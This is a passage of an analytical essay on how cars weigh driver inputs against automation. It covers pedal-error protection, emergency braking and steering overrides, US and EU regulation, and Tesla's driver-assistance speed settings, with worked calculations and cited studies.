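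A car joining a motorway in front of a faster lorry may be hit if it refuses to accelerate, so let *R* be 1,000. If the driver meant to brake and the car speeds up instead, it may run into slower traffic ahead, but it has some room, so let *M* be 100. The threshold is 1,000 ÷ 1,100, or about 91 per cent, so the car should obey unless it is almost certain that the press was a mistake. Doubling *M* lowers the threshold only to 83 per cent, so the designer doesn't need very precise estimates.

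The formula assumes that obeying a deliberate press does no harm, which is not always true. If *D* is the harm of obeying a deliberate press, the threshold becomes (*R* − *D*) ÷ (*R* − *D* + *M*). When *D* is greater than *R*, the car should refuse whatever *p* is. An example is a press for full power towards the end of a short residential street, as in Katy.

### Why a good detector still refuses sound presses

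Pedal errors are rare compared with correct presses, which makes *p* small even when a press looks suspicious. If 200 million American drivers each braked 20,000 times a year, they would brake 250 million times for each of the 16,000 crashes. I chose a rate well below the one in NHTSA's advice, reported by ISHN, which is almost a million times a year. That would be about 2,700 times a day, which seems far too many. Many errors cause no crash, so errors must be more common than crashes, though still rare.

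Suppose that one in 100,000 hard presses of the accelerator is a mistake, and that an excellent detector catches 99 per cent of mistakes and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of deliberate presses. Among 10 million hard presses, it would catch 99 of the 100 mistakes but also flag about 10,000 deliberate presses. A car that refused every flagged press would therefore refuse about 100 deliberate presses for each mistake it stopped.

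Whether that is acceptable depends on where the car is. A 1 per cent chance of a mistake is ten times the threshold for the car facing the wall, so that car should hold back. It is far below the 91 per cent threshold for the car in front of the lorry, which should obey even though the same detector has flagged the press.

A hard press is also more likely to be a mistake when there is an obstacle ahead. If one hard press in 100 is a mistake when a wall is just ahead, then 10,000 such presses include 100 mistakes. The detector catches 99 of them and wrongly flags about 10 of the other presses, so about nine in ten flagged presses are mistakes. This is a good reason for current systems to require an obstacle, if their sensors detect walls reliably. A special key has a similar effect, because people who choose to carry one are probably more likely than average to press the wrong pedal.

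### Less power, a delay, a second press or a speed cap

A car can also reduce torque, which falls between obeying and refusing. This suits parking, because the driver can still move the car. In the example of the wall, suppose reduced torque lowers the harm of a mistaken press from 1,000 to 200, and the harm of interfering with a deliberate one from 1 to 0.1. Reduced torque is then better than full power once *p* exceeds about 0.01 per cent, and refusal is better still only above about 0.45 per cent. The car can therefore reduce torque on weaker evidence than it would need to refuse. On a slip road, reduced torque would be a bad choice, because it could leave the car in front of the lorry without enough speed.

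A half-second delay gives the driver time to notice a mistaken press, but it may be too short for older drivers, who need the help most and are slower to move to the brake. It also holds back everyone who pulls out of a junction on purpose. A car approaching at 50 km/h covers 7 metres in that half second, which can use up much of the gap they are pulling into.

A second press of the accelerator is not good evidence that the driver meant the first, although a repeated turn signal is. A driver who presses the accelerator by mistake may well believe the brake has failed and pump the pedal, and Nakamura and colleagues found that older drivers tended to press the accelerator again after an error. If the car asked for a second press, it would treat these panicked presses as confirmation. Pressing a button on the steering wheel would be better evidence of intent, but a driver with a lorry behind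 has no time to look for one.

A speed cap is the most useful measure on open streets, but it would do little for a car parked a metre from a wall, because that collision happens at low speed. On a 30 mph street, a car could let the driver accelerate freely to 45 mph and then add no more power. At 45 mph it has less than two-fifths of the energy it would have at 73 mph, and the driver can still pull out of a junction or clear a blocked crossing. The cap should only stop the car from gaining speed and never brake it, in case the map wrongly places the car on a side street when it is on a motorway. The driver should also be able to lift the cap with a separate control that someone stamping on the wrong pedal is unlikely to press by accident.

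## Emergency systems that discount the driver's inputs

Pedal-error protection restrains a driver who is pressing a pedal too hard. Automatic emergency braking mostly helps a driver who has not reacted, and it usually stops intervening once the driver acts decisively. In September 2026, Tesla released a feature that is much harder to override. It can start steering while a person is driving manually, and it ignores the accelerator during the manoeuvre.

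### How drivers can stop emergency braking

Tesla's emergency braking works between about 3 and 124 mph. According to Tesla, the car stops braking if the driver turns the wheel sharply, accelerates hard, or presses and then releases the brake pedal. A sharp turn suggests that the driver is steering around the obstacle, and hard acceleration suggests they think the road is clear. Releasing the brake shows disagreement, but pressing it alone would not, because the car is braking too.

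The electric-car maker Polestar has a similar rule. According to *Safety interventions and warnings*, a chapter of the Polestar 2 manual, the driver has to press the accelerator firmly, past a certain threshold, to override the braking. The threshold probably helps because hard braking throws the driver's leg forward, so a light touch on the pedal may be an accident.

Tesla said in a document for an NHTSA investigation that it chose its braking interventions to minimise the risk of stopping drivers from making their own evasive manoeuvres. The system therefore switches off when it determines that the driver may be trying to avoid the crash by steering or braking.

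Braking can interfere with steering because both use the same tyre grip. On a dry road, tyres can provide roughly 9 metres per second squared of acceleration, and the braking and sideways parts combine like the short sides of a right-angled triangle. If the car brakes at 8.5, only √(9² − 8.5²), or about 3, is left for steering. Moving 2 metres sideways then takes about 1.2 seconds, compared with 0.9 seconds in a hard swerve at 5 metres per second squared.

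A driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake will press it hard, and the accelerator override will then cancel the braking they wanted. Limits on torque near obstacles help only at parking speeds. At higher speeds, designers have to choose between protecting these drivers and letting others override braking they don't need.

Designers can also reduce the need for overrides by making the car intervene less often. Polestar's cars respond only with high certainty, and may wait while the driver can still handle the hazard normally. They also don't brake automatically when moving forwards at walking pace or below, which avoids unwanted stops in tight spaces. But waiting makes some collisions worse. At 50 km/h, a car needs about 11 metres to stop with full braking. If it starts braking 8 metres from a stationary obstacle, it will hit the obstacle at about 25 km/h.

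### When the brakes come on for no reason

Tesla warns that emergency braking may be inappropriate or badly timed, for instance when there is debris on the road or a vehicle is only partly in the car's path. In the Teslas that NHTSA investigated, phantom braking slowed the car without stopping it, but it has brought some lorries to a complete stop.

In May 2023, NHTSA opened an investigation into false emergency braking on certain Freightliner trucks, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article for truck drivers. The agency had 18 complaints of braking without an obstacle, and some trucks stopped in their lane. The investigation is still open. Truck drivers have also told regulators that bridge shadows and guardrails on bends triggered the brakes. Because they were commenting on proposals to make automatic emergency braking compulsory, their reports show that such errors happen but not how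 often.

A stationary lorry in a motorway lane is very dangerous to the traffic behind it. When a false detection triggers the brakes, the lorry may lose only some of its speed if the driver can override the braking immediately, but it could stop and remain in the lane if the driver has to wait for the software to change its assessment.

### What the US standard allows

The US standard for emergency braking in cars and light trucks, FMVSS 127, treats a temporary override differently from an off switch. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) prohibits a manual control whose sole purpose is to deactivate the system. Carmakers asked to fit one, and the agency refused. The standard allows the car to deactivate the system automatically in certain situations. SEMA, which represents makers of aftermarket car parts, describes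 the exceptions for police vehicles as very limited.

Tesla currently lets drivers turn off emergency braking on the touchscreen while parked. The system turns back on at the start of the next drive, but the option would still appear to violate the US standard, so Tesla would have to remove it from new US cars.

A hard press on the accelerator still seems to be an acceptable way to override the braking. NHTSA does not specify when the car must brake or how hard, only that it must not hit the target in the tests, so the standard appears to leave carmakers free to decide which inputs end the braking. This is a sensible compromise because a driver can correct a single false activation but can't turn off the protection for a whole journey because the warnings are annoying. It works less well for drivers whose cars keep braking at shadows, since they would have to override the system every time.

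The standard requires emergency braking to operate between 10 and 145 km/h for a vehicle ahead, and up to 73 km/h for a pedestrian. On the test track, the car must avoid contact at speeds of up to 100 km/h. It must also pass two tests for false activation, although these can cover very few of the shadows, bridges and bends that a car will meet.

Carmakers argue that such demanding requirements will make cars brake unpredictably. John Bozzella, who leads their US trade group, repeated this objection in November 2026, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. Stopping distances partly support the objection. A car approaching a stationary vehicle at 100 km/h needs about 43 metres to stop if it brakes at 9 metres per second squared. But a driver who needs to move 2 metres sideways to get past can wait until about 25 metres away.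 The car therefore has to start braking while an alert driver may still be planning to steer around the obstacle.

The trade group sued to block the standard in January 2025. The court put the case on hold the following month at the government's request, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. Large carmakers currently have until 1 September 2029 to comply, and small ones until 1 September 2030. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving both deadlines back two years, to 2031 and 2032, in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Despite that title, the extension is still a proposal, open to public comment for 60 days after its official publication.

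NHTSA has become less optimistic about the technology. In 2024 it cited tests by IIHS, an American crash-testing organisation, in which cars approached a stationary vehicle at 70 km/h. Ten per cent of 2023 models avoided it in every run, compared with 56 per cent of 2024 models. The agency now says that progress has been slower than expected and that 2025 models still struggle at high speeds and in poor light. It is also asking for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected stops.

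Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a safety group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). NHTSA had estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives a year. A two-year delay would probably cause far fewer than 720 additional deaths, because new cars replace old ones slowly and almost all new cars already have some form of emergency braking. But if the delay reduces the pressure on carmakers to improve their systems, some people will die in crashes that better systems would have prevented.

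### Tesla's Automatic Collision Evasion

At high speeds, a car may be able to steer around an obstacle when it is too late to stop. In the example above, a car 30 metres from the stationary vehicle can no longer brake in time but can still swerve. At 40 km/h, braking is the better last resort, because the car needs about 7 metres to stop but 10 to swerve. On these assumptions, steering becomes the better option at just under 60 km/h.

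On 4 September 2026, Tesla announced Automatic Collision Evasion, the feature that switches on FSD during manual driving. A Tesla release note, which eastexsteve (2026) reposted on a forum in *Tesla's latest software update is a biggie*, lists two triggers. One is an imminent frontal collision that braking alone may not avoid. The other is a driver who is inattentive, for example while reaching towards the back seat, or who may have switched FSD off by accident.

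Tessie's *Version 2026.27.6* (2026), the note for a slightly later version, mentions only inattention and accidental cancellation, so it is unclear whether every car with the feature can also respond to an imminent collision.

Tesla's notes leave the detailed limits to the owner's manual, but several news outlets have described them. According to Teslarati (2026), the car swerves to avoid a frontal collision only on highways, below 85 mph, when the road is not slippery and the car has detected no pedestrians or cyclists. Notebookcheck's *It may soon be impossible to crash in a Tesla* adds that the highway must be divided, which should keep the car from swerving into oncoming traffic.

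The limits are looser when the driver is inattentive or seems to have cancelled FSD by mistake. The feature then works from about 36 to 137 km/h (22 to 85 mph), and not only on motorways, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *Tesla artık kazadan kaçmak için kontrolü devralabilecek*. The car may therefore take over on a road with oncoming traffic, though here it would normally have to resume ordinary driving rather than swerve.

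Once the feature takes over, the accelerator stops working. Light pressure on the brake slows the car but does not end the manoeuvre, and the driver has to steer firmly to regain control. Teslarati mentions only light braking, so a hard press might still cancel the manoeuvre, but Gear Live's *Tesla’s FSD Can Now Take the Wheel While You’re the One Driving* (2026) describes firm steering as the only way to cancel it.

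This is a large change from ordinary FSD. Tesla tells drivers they can switch ordinary FSD off by pressing the brake, and those who have learned this rule may brake in surprise and expect to get the steering back. Even if the new rule is better for emergencies, a driver has very little time to remember it during one.

Tesla wants to prevent panicked inputs from defeating the manoeuvre, according to Türkiye Gazetesi. That is a good reason to ignore the accelerator, since a startled driver may press it by mistake and send the car into the obstacle. Limiting the effect of the brake is also reasonable, because hard braking would use up grip that the car needs to swerve. But both arguments depend on the software being right about the danger.

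Tesla's approach is closer to the UN rules for Level 3 cars than to the Level 2 rules, which give priority to the driver's input. The approach makes sense when the driver is reaching into the back seat, but it is harder to justify when an attentive driver is deliberately steering.

Tesla describes the feature as taking over from manual driving, but the driver in the Katy crash had already engaged FSD and then overridden its speed. To protect someone in his position, if he had indeed passed out, Tesla would need to extend the feature to drivers who become inattentive during an override, so that the car ignores their foot on the accelerator.

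### Why a mistaken swerve is worse

Tesla presents the feature as a way to handle emergencies that braking alone cannot, and Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy called it "a guardian angel always looking out for you." The software can react while a distracted driver is still looking up, and it can use nearly all of the tyres' grip.

Electrek accepts that such a system could prevent crashes but worries about false alarms. It has reported on FSD swerving towards a ditch for no apparent reason and braking for obstacles that weren't there. A car that swerves needlessly may hit someone in the next lane who had no warning, whereas one that brakes needlessly stays in its lane and its brake lights warn the driver behind.

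Suppose, using invented numbers, that each justified intervention prevents one crash, and that one in 1,000 false brakings and one in 20 false swerves cause an equally serious crash. Emergency braking would then do more good than harm if it had fewer than 1,000 false activations for each justified one. For emergency steering, the limit would be 20. Tesla's restrictions on roads and conditions make a false swerve less dangerous, but they do not protect a motorcyclist in the next lane whom the cameras have missed.

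At launch, Tesla had not published a rate of false activations, according to Gear Live. Very little public evidence has appeared since. On 28 September 2026, an owner posted a video in which FSD switched itself back on as the car was about to hit a kerb. Teslarati thinks the car was responding to inattention or accidental cancellation rather than an imminent frontal collision. The video shows that the feature can work, but people are more likely to share a dramatic success than an unnecessary intervention that did no harm. A useful record would count all activations and how often the driver resisted.

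Correcting an accidental cancellation could be the most dangerous use of the feature, though Electrek is less concerned about it. Suppose FSD misreads the lane markings and drifts towards a barrier, and the driver pulls the wheel and cancels it. If the software treats the pull as an accident, it may switch itself back on and steer towards the barrier again. As with phantom braking, the software's own mistake would make the driver's correction look wrong. A car should therefore require strong evidence from the cabin, such as a driver looking away, before it reverses a cancellation.

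Electrek also asked whether drivers can turn the feature off. According to Teslarati, it works only if both FSD and emergency braking are enabled, so disabling either should prevent it. But drivers who want the car to brake in an emergency but not steer would have to give up FSD altogether. A separate switch would suit them better.

### An experiment in emergency steering

Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions*, tested how much control a driver should keep during a swerve. They put 48 people aged 20 to 30 in a simulated car with its speed fixed at 60 km/h. Pedestrians, deer and other vehicles entered the lane from the right, about one second ahead, and the automation steered left to avoid them.

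Three groups of 16 people each drove with a different steering design. In one design, drivers could turn the steering wheel and feel the automation's force, but had no effect on the car's path. The other two used spring-like shared control, one with a weak motor and one with a strong one. The team calls the spring's stiffness the automation's impedance. Holding the wheel 30 degrees away from the planned angle took about 3 newton metres with the weak motor and 10 with the strong one.

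The automation worked correctly for the first eight obstacles, then failed without warning in the last drive. For half of each group, it did nothing when an obstacle appeared, and for the other half, it steered into oncoming traffic when there was nothing to avoid. The table shows how many of these encounters ended in a collision.

| Steering design | Automation worked | Automation did nothing | Automation steered wrongly |
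|---|---|---|---|
| Driver disconnected | 0 of 128 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Strong motor | 6 of 128 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Weak motor | 29 of 128 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

When the automation worked, drivers who could resist it made the outcome worse, especially with the weak motor. When it steered wrongly, most drivers with the weak motor saved themselves by resisting it, but the strong motor was hardly better than disconnecting the driver. Participants with the strong motor reported that they had recognised the mistake but found it hard to overpower the motor in time.

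The differences when the automation did nothing could be due to chance. Drivers with the weak motor hit 23 per cent of obstacles when the automation helped and 25 per cent (2 of 8) when it did not, so the weak motor may have helped little. However, eight encounters are very few, and the study had no group that always drove unaided.

These results also suggest how reliable the automation must be before a strong motor is worthwhile. Compared with the weak motor, it reduced collisions by 18 percentage points when the automation was right and increased them by 50 points when it steered wrongly. If *f* is the share of interventions that are false, the strong motor leads to fewer collisions when:

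18 × (1 − *f*) > 50 × *f*

This is true when *f* is below about 26 per cent. Real emergencies are so rare that even a very good detector could exceed that figure. The estimate is rough because only eight people in each group experienced the false swerve. It also treats all collisions as equally serious, but a head-on collision is usually worse than hitting a deer, so the acceptable share of false swerves should probably be lower.

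Real drivers may also respond differently. Bhardwaj and colleagues told participants that the automation would always help and advised them to keep their hands on the wheel. A Tesla driver who did not expect the car to steer might resist sooner, while one reaching into the back seat could not resist at all.

### Keeping the driver connected to the wheels

In most cars, a steering column physically connects the steering wheel to the front wheels. A motor can push against the driver, but the driver still affects where the car goes. A steer-by-wire car sends the steering command electronically, so the software can ignore the driver's steering throughout the manoeuvre.

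Disconnecting the driver from the steering prevents a startled pull from ruining a good swerve. It also prevents a powerful motor from jerking the steering wheel and injuring the driver's hands. But the driver can't correct a bad swerve, and Bhardwaj and colleagues note that the law and industry guidelines expect drivers to keep some control. Polestar, for example, lets drivers override any steering intervention by steering intentionally.

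Tesla's collision feature accepts some of the driver's inputs and ignores others. It disconnects the accelerator, but the brake still slows the car, and drivers can override the steering if they turn the wheel hard enough. The steering override is of little use if it takes too much force.

Bhardwaj and colleagues propose having the motor resist the driver firmly when the automation's confidence is high and yield more easily when it is low. This should help when rain or glare lowers the software's confidence in its detections, but not when a detection is wrong and the software's confidence in it is still high.

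### Returning control after the manoeuvre

In the experiment, the automation steered the car back to the centre of its lane before asking the driver to take over. It showed a message, added a beep every two seconds if the driver had not responded after four seconds, and kept steering until the driver pressed a button. Drivers who had been disconnected did not take clearly longer to resume control than the others. But the manoeuvre lasted only about three seconds, so they had little time to lose track of the traffic.

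Descriptions of Tesla's procedure differ. Teslarati reports that the car chimes to hand back control once the danger has passed, but according to Tessie's copy of the release note, FSD keeps the car safe and then continues to drive. If the car stops steering after the chime, a driver who is still shaken or looking away could drift out of the lane. If it keeps driving, someone who never switched FSD on may not realise it is active. The car should keep steering until the driver has both hands on the wheel and confirms they are ready, and it should tell them clearly throughout that it is steering.

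## What drivers correct, and the settings they are offered

Emergencies are rare, and most disagreements between drivers and their cars are about everyday matters, such as how fast to take a roundabout. Carmakers can prevent some of these disagreements by letting drivers choose a speed or driving style in advance. But many drivers want to go faster than the law allows, so a setting that suits the driver may put other people at risk.

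### A week of commuting in a Porsche

To find out why drivers correct their cars, Schwager and colleagues lent Porsche employees a Cayenne or a 911 for a week of commuting in south-western Germany. The Level 1 assistance system controlled the speed while the driver steered. It used map data and a camera that reads road signs to plan a speed curve, which gives a speed for each point of the road ahead. It kept to the speed limit, slowed for bends, turns and roundabouts, and followed the vehicle in front. It did not respond to red lights or give way to other traffic.

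Participants already knew the system and their route. The team asked them to use the system as much as possible but to intervene whenever they wanted, then hand back control and record their reason aloud on a phone. Of the 26 participants, 17 produced usable data. They drove 4,334 km and intervened 3,335 times, or once every 1.7 minutes and about 20 times per commute.

Asking drivers why they took over works better with volunteers than with customers. Tesla used to show FSD drivers a menu after each takeover, with the options "Parking", "Navigation", "Critical" and "Other", and it stayed on screen until they chose one. Many owners found this so annoying that they chose "Critical" every time, according to Teslarati's *Tesla removed the most annoying part of Full Self-Driving* (2026). Tesla dropped the menu in version 15.

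Schwager and colleagues weighted drivers equally so that people with long commutes did not dominate the results. With this weighting, 53.7 per cent of interventions came from personal preference, meaning the system was working as intended but the driver wanted something else. Another 27.7 per cent were responses to traffic outside the system's operational design domain. Nearly half of these were braking to give way, and a quarter were braking for red lights. Wrong input data, such as a missed vehicle ahead or an incorrect speed limit, accounted for 12.3 per cent. The rest were slips or had other or unknown reasons.

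Perfect sensors and maps would therefore have prevented only about one correction in eight. If the system had also handled all the traffic, about nine in ten of the remaining corrections would have been matters of preference.

### Comfort against the speed limit

The most common preference was about speed on straight roads, and it accounted for about a quarter of all interventions. In 85 per cent of these cases, the driver raised the speed above the legal limit, usually by increasing the set speed slightly and otherwise by pressing the accelerator.

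Some drivers also disliked the timing of the car's speed changes. The system sped up only after passing a sign with a higher limit, while these drivers accelerated before reaching it. Counting the straight-road cases as well, nearly three in ten interventions took the car over the limit. A few of these drivers may still have been within the law, because European speedometers must not show less than the true speed and usually show slightly more.

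During turns, the drivers asked for a lower speed about as often as a higher one, so no single speed would have satisfied everyone. At roundabouts, nearly all their corrections were towards a higher speed.

The drivers differed widely. Two of the 17 never set the speed above the limit, and only three ever set it below. Six drivers made more than 80 per cent of the corrections to brake later for a lower limit. Part of this variation comes from their routes, since drivers can only correct the car in a roundabout if their route includes one. But a default that suits one driver will irritate another.

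### Whether corrections make drivers unhappy

At the end of the week, nine of the 17 drivers were satisfied with the system, six were neutral and two were dissatisfied. All 17 agreed that they would be more satisfied if they had to intervene less, which is unsurprising. Thirteen were satisfied with how the car behaved when they did not intervene.

The team also found that drivers who intervened more often tended to be less satisfied. They measured this with Spearman's correlation, which compares how the drivers rank on two measures. It is 1 if the rankings match, −1 if they are opposite and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation with satisfaction was −0.60 for interventions per minute and −0.53 for interventions per drive. Correlations this strong would be unlikely to arise by chance, with p-values of about 0.01 and 0.03. Commute length had almost no relationship with satisfaction.

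The correlation was −0.53 for interventions per minute within the system's operational design domain and −0.32 for those outside it, though the second figure could easily be due to chance. Schwager and colleagues suggest that drivers are more lenient about situations the system was never meant to handle. That is plausible, but 17 drivers are too few to show that the two correlations really differ.

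The study can't establish that corrections cause dissatisfaction, because drivers who dislike a system may also correct it more often. The procedure may have strengthened the link, since drivers had to record an explanation for each correction. The participants also worked for a sports car maker and steered the cars themselves. Ordinary customers in Level 2 cars might correct different things, and less often. The reasons the drivers gave are therefore more useful than the exact percentages.

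### Do people want a car that drives as they do?

A carmaker that wants fewer corrections could try to copy each driver's own style, but researchers disagree about whether drivers would like the result.

Basu, Yang and colleagues tested the idea in a driving simulator in *Do you want your autonomous car to drive like you?* (2017) and found that people preferred a more defensive style than their own. Participants chose the style they believed was theirs, but they actually drove more aggressively. In *The exploration of autonomous vehicle driving styles* (2016), Yusof and colleagues had people ride as passengers and also concluded that both aggressive and defensive drivers prefer a defensive car.

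Schwager and colleagues cite two studies that found the opposite. *Should my car drive as I do?* (Griesche and colleagues, 2016) and *Drivers trust, acceptance, and takeover behaviors in fully automated vehicles* (Ma and Zhang, 2021) found that drivers preferred a style close to their own, so aggressive drivers did want an aggressive car. Age may matter too. *Driving comfort, enjoyment and acceptance of automated driving* (Hartwich, Beggiato and Krems, 2018) found that younger drivers liked a familiar style, while older drivers preferred one that tended to be faster than their own.

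These studies are hard to compare because they used different traffic situations, and most did not put the participant in the driver's seat on a real road. A passenger without a brake pedal has good reason to want a cautious car. Someone in a simulator is in no danger and no hurry, so their tolerance for risk and delay may be unrealistic.

The result from Basu and colleagues suggests another explanation. If people misjudge how they drive, studies based on drivers' descriptions of their own style may find that they want a car that drives like them, while studies that measure their driving find that they want a calmer one. A carmaker that copies a driver's habits could therefore produce a car that the driver finds too aggressive.

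The Porsche commuters, who sat in the driver's seat on real roads, mostly asked for more speed. But they were correcting a car that obeyed every speed limit, and the team did not compare their corrections with their manual driving. So they may have wanted a car that drove like them, or only one slightly less cautious than the one they were given.

### From a set speed to Mad Max

The simplest settings control a single quantity. With adaptive cruise control, the driver chooses a speed and a following gap. The gap is usually set as a time, so the distance grows with speed. At 100 km/h, one second is 28 metres and two seconds is 56. Only about 1 per cent of the interventions in the Porsche study concerned how the car followed others, possibly because drivers could adjust the gap in advance, though the team did not count those adjustments.

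A driving style combines several quantities in one choice. Tesla offers five speed profiles for FSD in the United States and describes them as follows:

| Speed profile | How the car drives |
|---|---|
| Sloth | At or below the speed limit |
| Chill | In slower lanes, with very few lane changes |
| Standard | At normal speed, matching the flow of traffic |
| Hurry | Faster, with more frequent lane changes |
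| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry, with more frequent lane changes |

Sloth is the default profile and the only one for which Tesla promises that the car will keep to the speed limit. In every profile, the car's speed also depends on the posted limit, the speed of nearby vehicles and how fast other Teslas have driven on the same road.

Until version 14 of Tesla's FSD came out in October 2025, owners could set their own maximum speed. A writer for Electrek used to set the car to 10 km/h over the limit and now has to choose between profiles that are too slow and one that is sometimes wrong. Other owners complain that Standard is too fast, that Mad Max sometimes drives below the limit, and that the profiles change from one software update to the next (凤凰网, *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满*, 2026). Some owners say they often take over only because the speed is wrong.

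Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy has declined to bring the old setting back, calling it an "anti pattern", a programmer's term for a common solution that works badly. Tesla would rather train the software to match each driver's preferences. One reasonable argument against a fixed number is that 10 km/h over the limit may suit a dry motorway but be reckless outside a school, while a driving style can in principle adapt to both.

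The owners still have the better argument. A single list of five profiles controls both speed and overtaking, so a driver who wants to overtake often has to accept higher speeds as well. The driver also pays the fine if the car speeds, and so should be able to limit its speed. Tesla says it already offers such a limit in Europe, where the driver can raise or lower a maximum speed with the scroll button and the software sets the car's speed below it.

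### Rolling stops and speeding in the United States

An early version of Tesla's FSD offered driving styles that let the car illegally roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph, but only if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby and all the roads had limits of 30 mph or less. After discussions with NHTSA, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars in early 2022 and disabled the option with a software update. Tesla knew of no crashes caused by the option. The current profile descriptions do not include rolling stops.

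Many people roll through empty junctions, so the rolling-stop option probably matched what some drivers wanted. But its safeguards depended on the cameras. A full stop gives the car and its driver more time to notice a cyclist the software has missed, and the option removed that time exactly when the software had wrongly classified the junction as clear.

Mad Max, by contrast, was still available in the United States in June 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal (2026). NHTSA had asked Tesla for more information about it in October 2025, after drivers reported on social media that it could exceed speed limits. The agency added that the person behind the wheel is "fully responsible" for obeying traffic laws, according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025). Earlier that month, NHTSA had opened a broader investigation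 of 2.9 million Teslas with FSD over traffic violations, based on 58 reports that included 14 crashes.

It is hard to justify, on principle, forbidding a car to roll through an empty junction at walking pace while letting it exceed the speed limit beside a pavement. Custom probably explains the difference better than risk does. Drivers have been able to set cruise control above the limit for decades, but no earlier car had a setting for ignoring stop signs.

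The driver's responsibility is also a poor explanation, because it would have applied equally to rolling stops. It can't apply to Tesla's Robotaxis, because the company's software drives them. In October 2026, NHTSA began assessing a petition alleging that these cars exceed the speed limit in active school zones.

### Speed warnings that drivers can override

Under Regulation 2019/2144, the European Union has required intelligent speed assistance, which discourages speeding, in new car models since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024. The car works out the speed limit from road signs, map data or both, and responds when the driver exceeds it.

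Carmakers can choose between four responses. The car can show a visual warning followed by either a sound or a vibration. It can make the accelerator push back against the driver's foot. Or it can reduce the engine's power, though the driver can still go faster by pressing the pedal harder. The driver can switch the system off, but it comes back on the next time the car starts.

Drivers therefore have the final decision on speed, which makes sense because cars misread signs. A car that applied a slip road's limit on the motorway would be dangerous if the driver could not override it. However, a determined driver can also ignore the warnings or switch them off at the start of every trip.

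In all four designs, though, a driver who wants to speed has to keep acting, even if that only means holding a foot on the pedal. With a setting that makes the software exceed the limit, the driver decides once and the car then speeds by itself.

### How far over the limit Europe will let a Tesla drive

In April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, gave FSD a provisional approval that other EU countries could choose to accept. The European version left out the American speed profiles. Instead, drivers could set a speed offset of up to 50 per cent above the detected limit, which allowed 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport regulator, explained that the car still adapted its speed to the situation, so it did not always use the whole margin. Another function, Contextual Max Speed, lets the car follow the speed of other traffic when the limit is uncertain.

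Traficom reported two justifications for the offset: the software sometimes gets the limit wrong and would otherwise drive too slowly, and a car that keeps exactly to the limit may disrupt faster traffic. The best argument for the offset is that it lets drivers keep up with traffic without pressing the accelerator. Tesla warns European owners that if they press the accelerator while FSD is active, the car may not brake for obstacles or may fail to hold its lane in a bend.

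Traficom also pointed out that the offset lets drivers speed deliberately, and that many probably would, because speeding is very common in Finland. In an April letter, the Swedish Transport Administration recommended that Sweden's partners vote against EU-wide approval unless Tesla removed the function, according to Claims Journal. Estonia and Denmark had accepted the Dutch approval and emphasised that the driver remains responsible. In September, the campaign group ETSC argued in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) that the EU should reject both the offset and the contextual function.

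A Belgian road-safety group's test gave the critics some evidence. *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that FSD exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones the group tested around Brussels and tried to pass cyclists where this was illegal. Belgium had already allowed the system. A smaller offset would prevent only some of this behaviour, because a car can also speed when it misreads a sign, and the offset doesn't control where the car passes cyclists.

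Germany ended the deadlock in October by agreeing with Tesla on a maximum of 10 per cent over the speed limit, according to CNA's *Musk welcomes German backing for Tesla driver assistance tech*. RDW approved the change on 3 November, as Afonso reported in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (2026). The margin now returns to zero whenever the car starts, according to Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026), so a driver who wants to speed has to set it again, much as intelligent speed assistance switches itself back on. RDW also approved a new name for the system, Tesla Assisted Driving.

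Lautier reports in *Tesla : fini le pilote automatique à 150 km/h* that the update has since reached European cars, but that Sweden still wants no margin at all. Ten countries now allow the system. Member states may vote on EU-wide approval on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). Tesla needs the support of at least 15 of the 27, representing 65 per cent of the population. If the system is approved, Traficom expects the EU to adapt its general rules within about two years, which would allow every manufacturer to use the same technology.

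### Choosing for other people

Suppose a child steps into the road 12.7 metres ahead of a car in a 30 km/h zone, and the car starts to brake one second later at 8 metres per second squared. At 30 km/h, it stops just in time. At 33 km/h, the most the new European cap allows, it hits the child at about 19 km/h. At 45 km/h, it hits the child at almost full speed. A car with faster-reacting software will stop in a shorter distance, but in some cases only a car travelling more slowly will stop in time.

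Over a kilometre of such streets, driving at 33 km/h instead of 30 saves the driver 11 seconds, and driving at 45 saves 40. But the child bears most of the risk, so the driver's willingness to accept it does not justify the setting, and fining the driver afterwards does not help the child.

That objection does not apply to most of the preferences in the Porsche study. A carmaker can let drivers choose gentler acceleration, a longer following gap or a lower speed in bends, because these choices rarely endanger anyone. Some drivers want settings that would protect other people. In InsideEVs' *‘Constantly’: Woman Says Her Tesla Always Cuts Off People*, one owner complained that FSD kept moving into lanes just ahead of other cars, which made her look like a bad driver.

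A small margin over the speed limit is easier to defend on a motorway, where there are no pedestrians and a slow car may force others to brake or overtake. A percentage cap partly reflects this, since 10 per cent is 13 km/h at 130 but 3 km/h at 30. Regulators could also allow no margin where people walk or cycle. Drivers could still use the accelerator if the car had misread a sign. This compromise would meet much of Sweden's objection without making the car obstruct faster motorway traffic.

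The speed-camera slowdown in version 15 of FSD protects the driver from a fine but does little for anyone crossing the next street. If the driver cancels it twice at the same camera, the car no longer slows there, according to Teslarati. Relaxing the attention monitoring in the faster profiles also mainly benefits the driver. Tightening it would make more sense, because a driver going faster has less time to correct a mistake.

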